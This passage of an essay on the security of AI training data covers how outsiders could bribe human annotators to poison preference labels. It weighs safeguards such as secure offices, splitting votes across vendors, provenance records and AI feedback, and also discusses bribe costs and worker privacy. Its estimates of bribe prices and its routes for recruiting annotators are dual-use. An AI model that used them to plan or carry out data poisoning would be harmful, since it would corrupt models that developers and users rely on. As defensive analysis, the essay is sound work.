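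The directive also requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another and forbids platforms from monitoring it. A briber with an account could look for recruits there without the platform seeing. Annotators could also use it to warn one another about a suspicious offer, and a vendor that pays for reports of such offers would want them to.

### Secure offices, domestic staff and several vendors

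A secure office makes account renting much harder and lets supervisors notice a second phone, but they still cannot tell whether a judgement is sincere. TaskUs had a supervised office and a phone ban, and the lawyers suing it allege that employees there recruited their own colleagues. Bringing annotators together may therefore make it easier for a briber to find willing annotators.

Hiring in the developer's own country mainly raises the chance of prosecution. The median American data worker in the AWU-CWA survey earned $22,620 a year. If annotators had a 5% chance of being caught, and one in a hundred of those caught spent a year in prison, the lost wages would add about $11 to the lowest acceptable bribe. But American generalists have little or no job premium, so they may have less to lose from dismissal than someone in Nairobi with few alternatives. The developer would also pay $15 an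 hour for some work that it could buy for $2, and would lose annotators who know other languages and places.

Splitting the work among vendors helps if an attack needs a certain share of the labels. Suppose it needs 5% and each of three vendors supplies a third. An outsider with recruits at only one vendor then has to corrupt 15% of that vendor's labels, which should be easier to notice. But if the attack needs a fixed number of labels, the outsider can choose the vendor with the weakest checks, and adding vendors gives them more to choose from.

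A better use of several vendors is to get each of the three votes on an item from a different vendor. Recruits at a single vendor could then cast only one vote per item, and their label would win only when an honest annotator at another vendor happened to agree. However, the developer would have to keep instructions consistent across three vendors, and more people would know about the project. The three groups would also overlap somewhat, because some annotators work for several companies, as Fuentes did.

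### Records of who labelled what

A provenance record shows which worker made a label, when, under which instructions, who reviewed it and which training runs used it. If a vendor catches one bribed annotator, the developer can find that person's other labels, remove them and retrain the model. This makes the bribe worth less to the briber, even if the worker's price stays the same. Digital signatures can show that nobody altered a label after the annotator submitted it, but not that the annotator labeled honestly.

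Provenance records deter workers only if they still have something to lose when the fault is discovered. If annotators had a 90% chance of keeping their job each week, only about 6% would still be there after six months, compared with about 59% if the chance were 98%. The records are therefore a much better deterrent in steady jobs. A vendor could also hold back some pay until the developer had tested the model, but few low-paid workers could afford to wait that long.

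### Replacing people with AI feedback

Developers can also have a model make comparisons that people used to make. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) describes a method in which a model applies written principles to judge which of two answers is less harmful, while people still label helpfulness. *RLAIF* (Lee et al., Google, 2023) compares AI feedback with human feedback on a summarisation task. Human judges preferred the summaries of a model trained on AI feedback to those of a model trained on neither kind 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback.

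AI feedback is cheap and removes many of the annotators an outsider could bribe. But the judging model also learned from human data, and if that data was poisoned, the same fault could affect every comparison the model makes. Taking three labels from the model would help less than taking one from each of three independent people, because the model would tend to repeat its errors.

The remaining people also become more important, because someone who writes the principles or checks the judging model against a small set of human labels can influence far more comparisons than an ordinary annotator. These people are more likely to be well-paid staff. In the steadier job from the table, an employee who earns $1,000 a week more than they could elsewhere would lose $49,000 if dismissed. At a 5% detection probability, that loss alone puts the lowest acceptable bribe at $2,450. A wealthy briber could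 easily afford this, but approaching a developer's own employees would carry a greater risk of exposure than messaging contractors.

Nor does AI feedback replace all human work, since developers still pay experts to write rubrics and ideal answers.

### Security advice and workers' demands

In May 2025 the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, a guide for organisations that train or use AI. It recommends reliable data sources, provenance records, digital signatures and limits on who can access data. In January 2025, in advice about North Korean IT workers, the FBI advised companies to verify remote workers' identities during interviews, when they start and throughout their employment.

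Workers' organisations have different concerns but agree on some of the remedies. The American union CWA describes data work as part of a "highly opaque and fissured global supply chain". If a developer recorded every company in that chain, it would know where its labels came from, and annotators could more easily find out who was responsible for unpaid wages. Kenya's Data Labelers Association campaigns for better pay and conditions, which would also give annotators more to lose by taking a bribe.

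Security and workers' privacy conflict over monitoring. The FBI recommends continual identity checks, which resemble the repeated checks that noyb wants regulators to investigate. The labour group Coworker.org warns in *Little Tech Goes Global* (2025) that surveillance often happens without workers' knowledge, consent or protection. Security staff investigating a poisoned model would also want records going back months or years, but workers have good reason to want recordings of their screens and faces deleted quickly.

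Separate rules for each kind of record would settle part of this dispute. A developer could keep each label for years with a coded worker number, while the vendor kept the list matching numbers to names and released a name only for an investigation. Neither would need to keep keystroke logs or face scans to trace a bad batch of labels.
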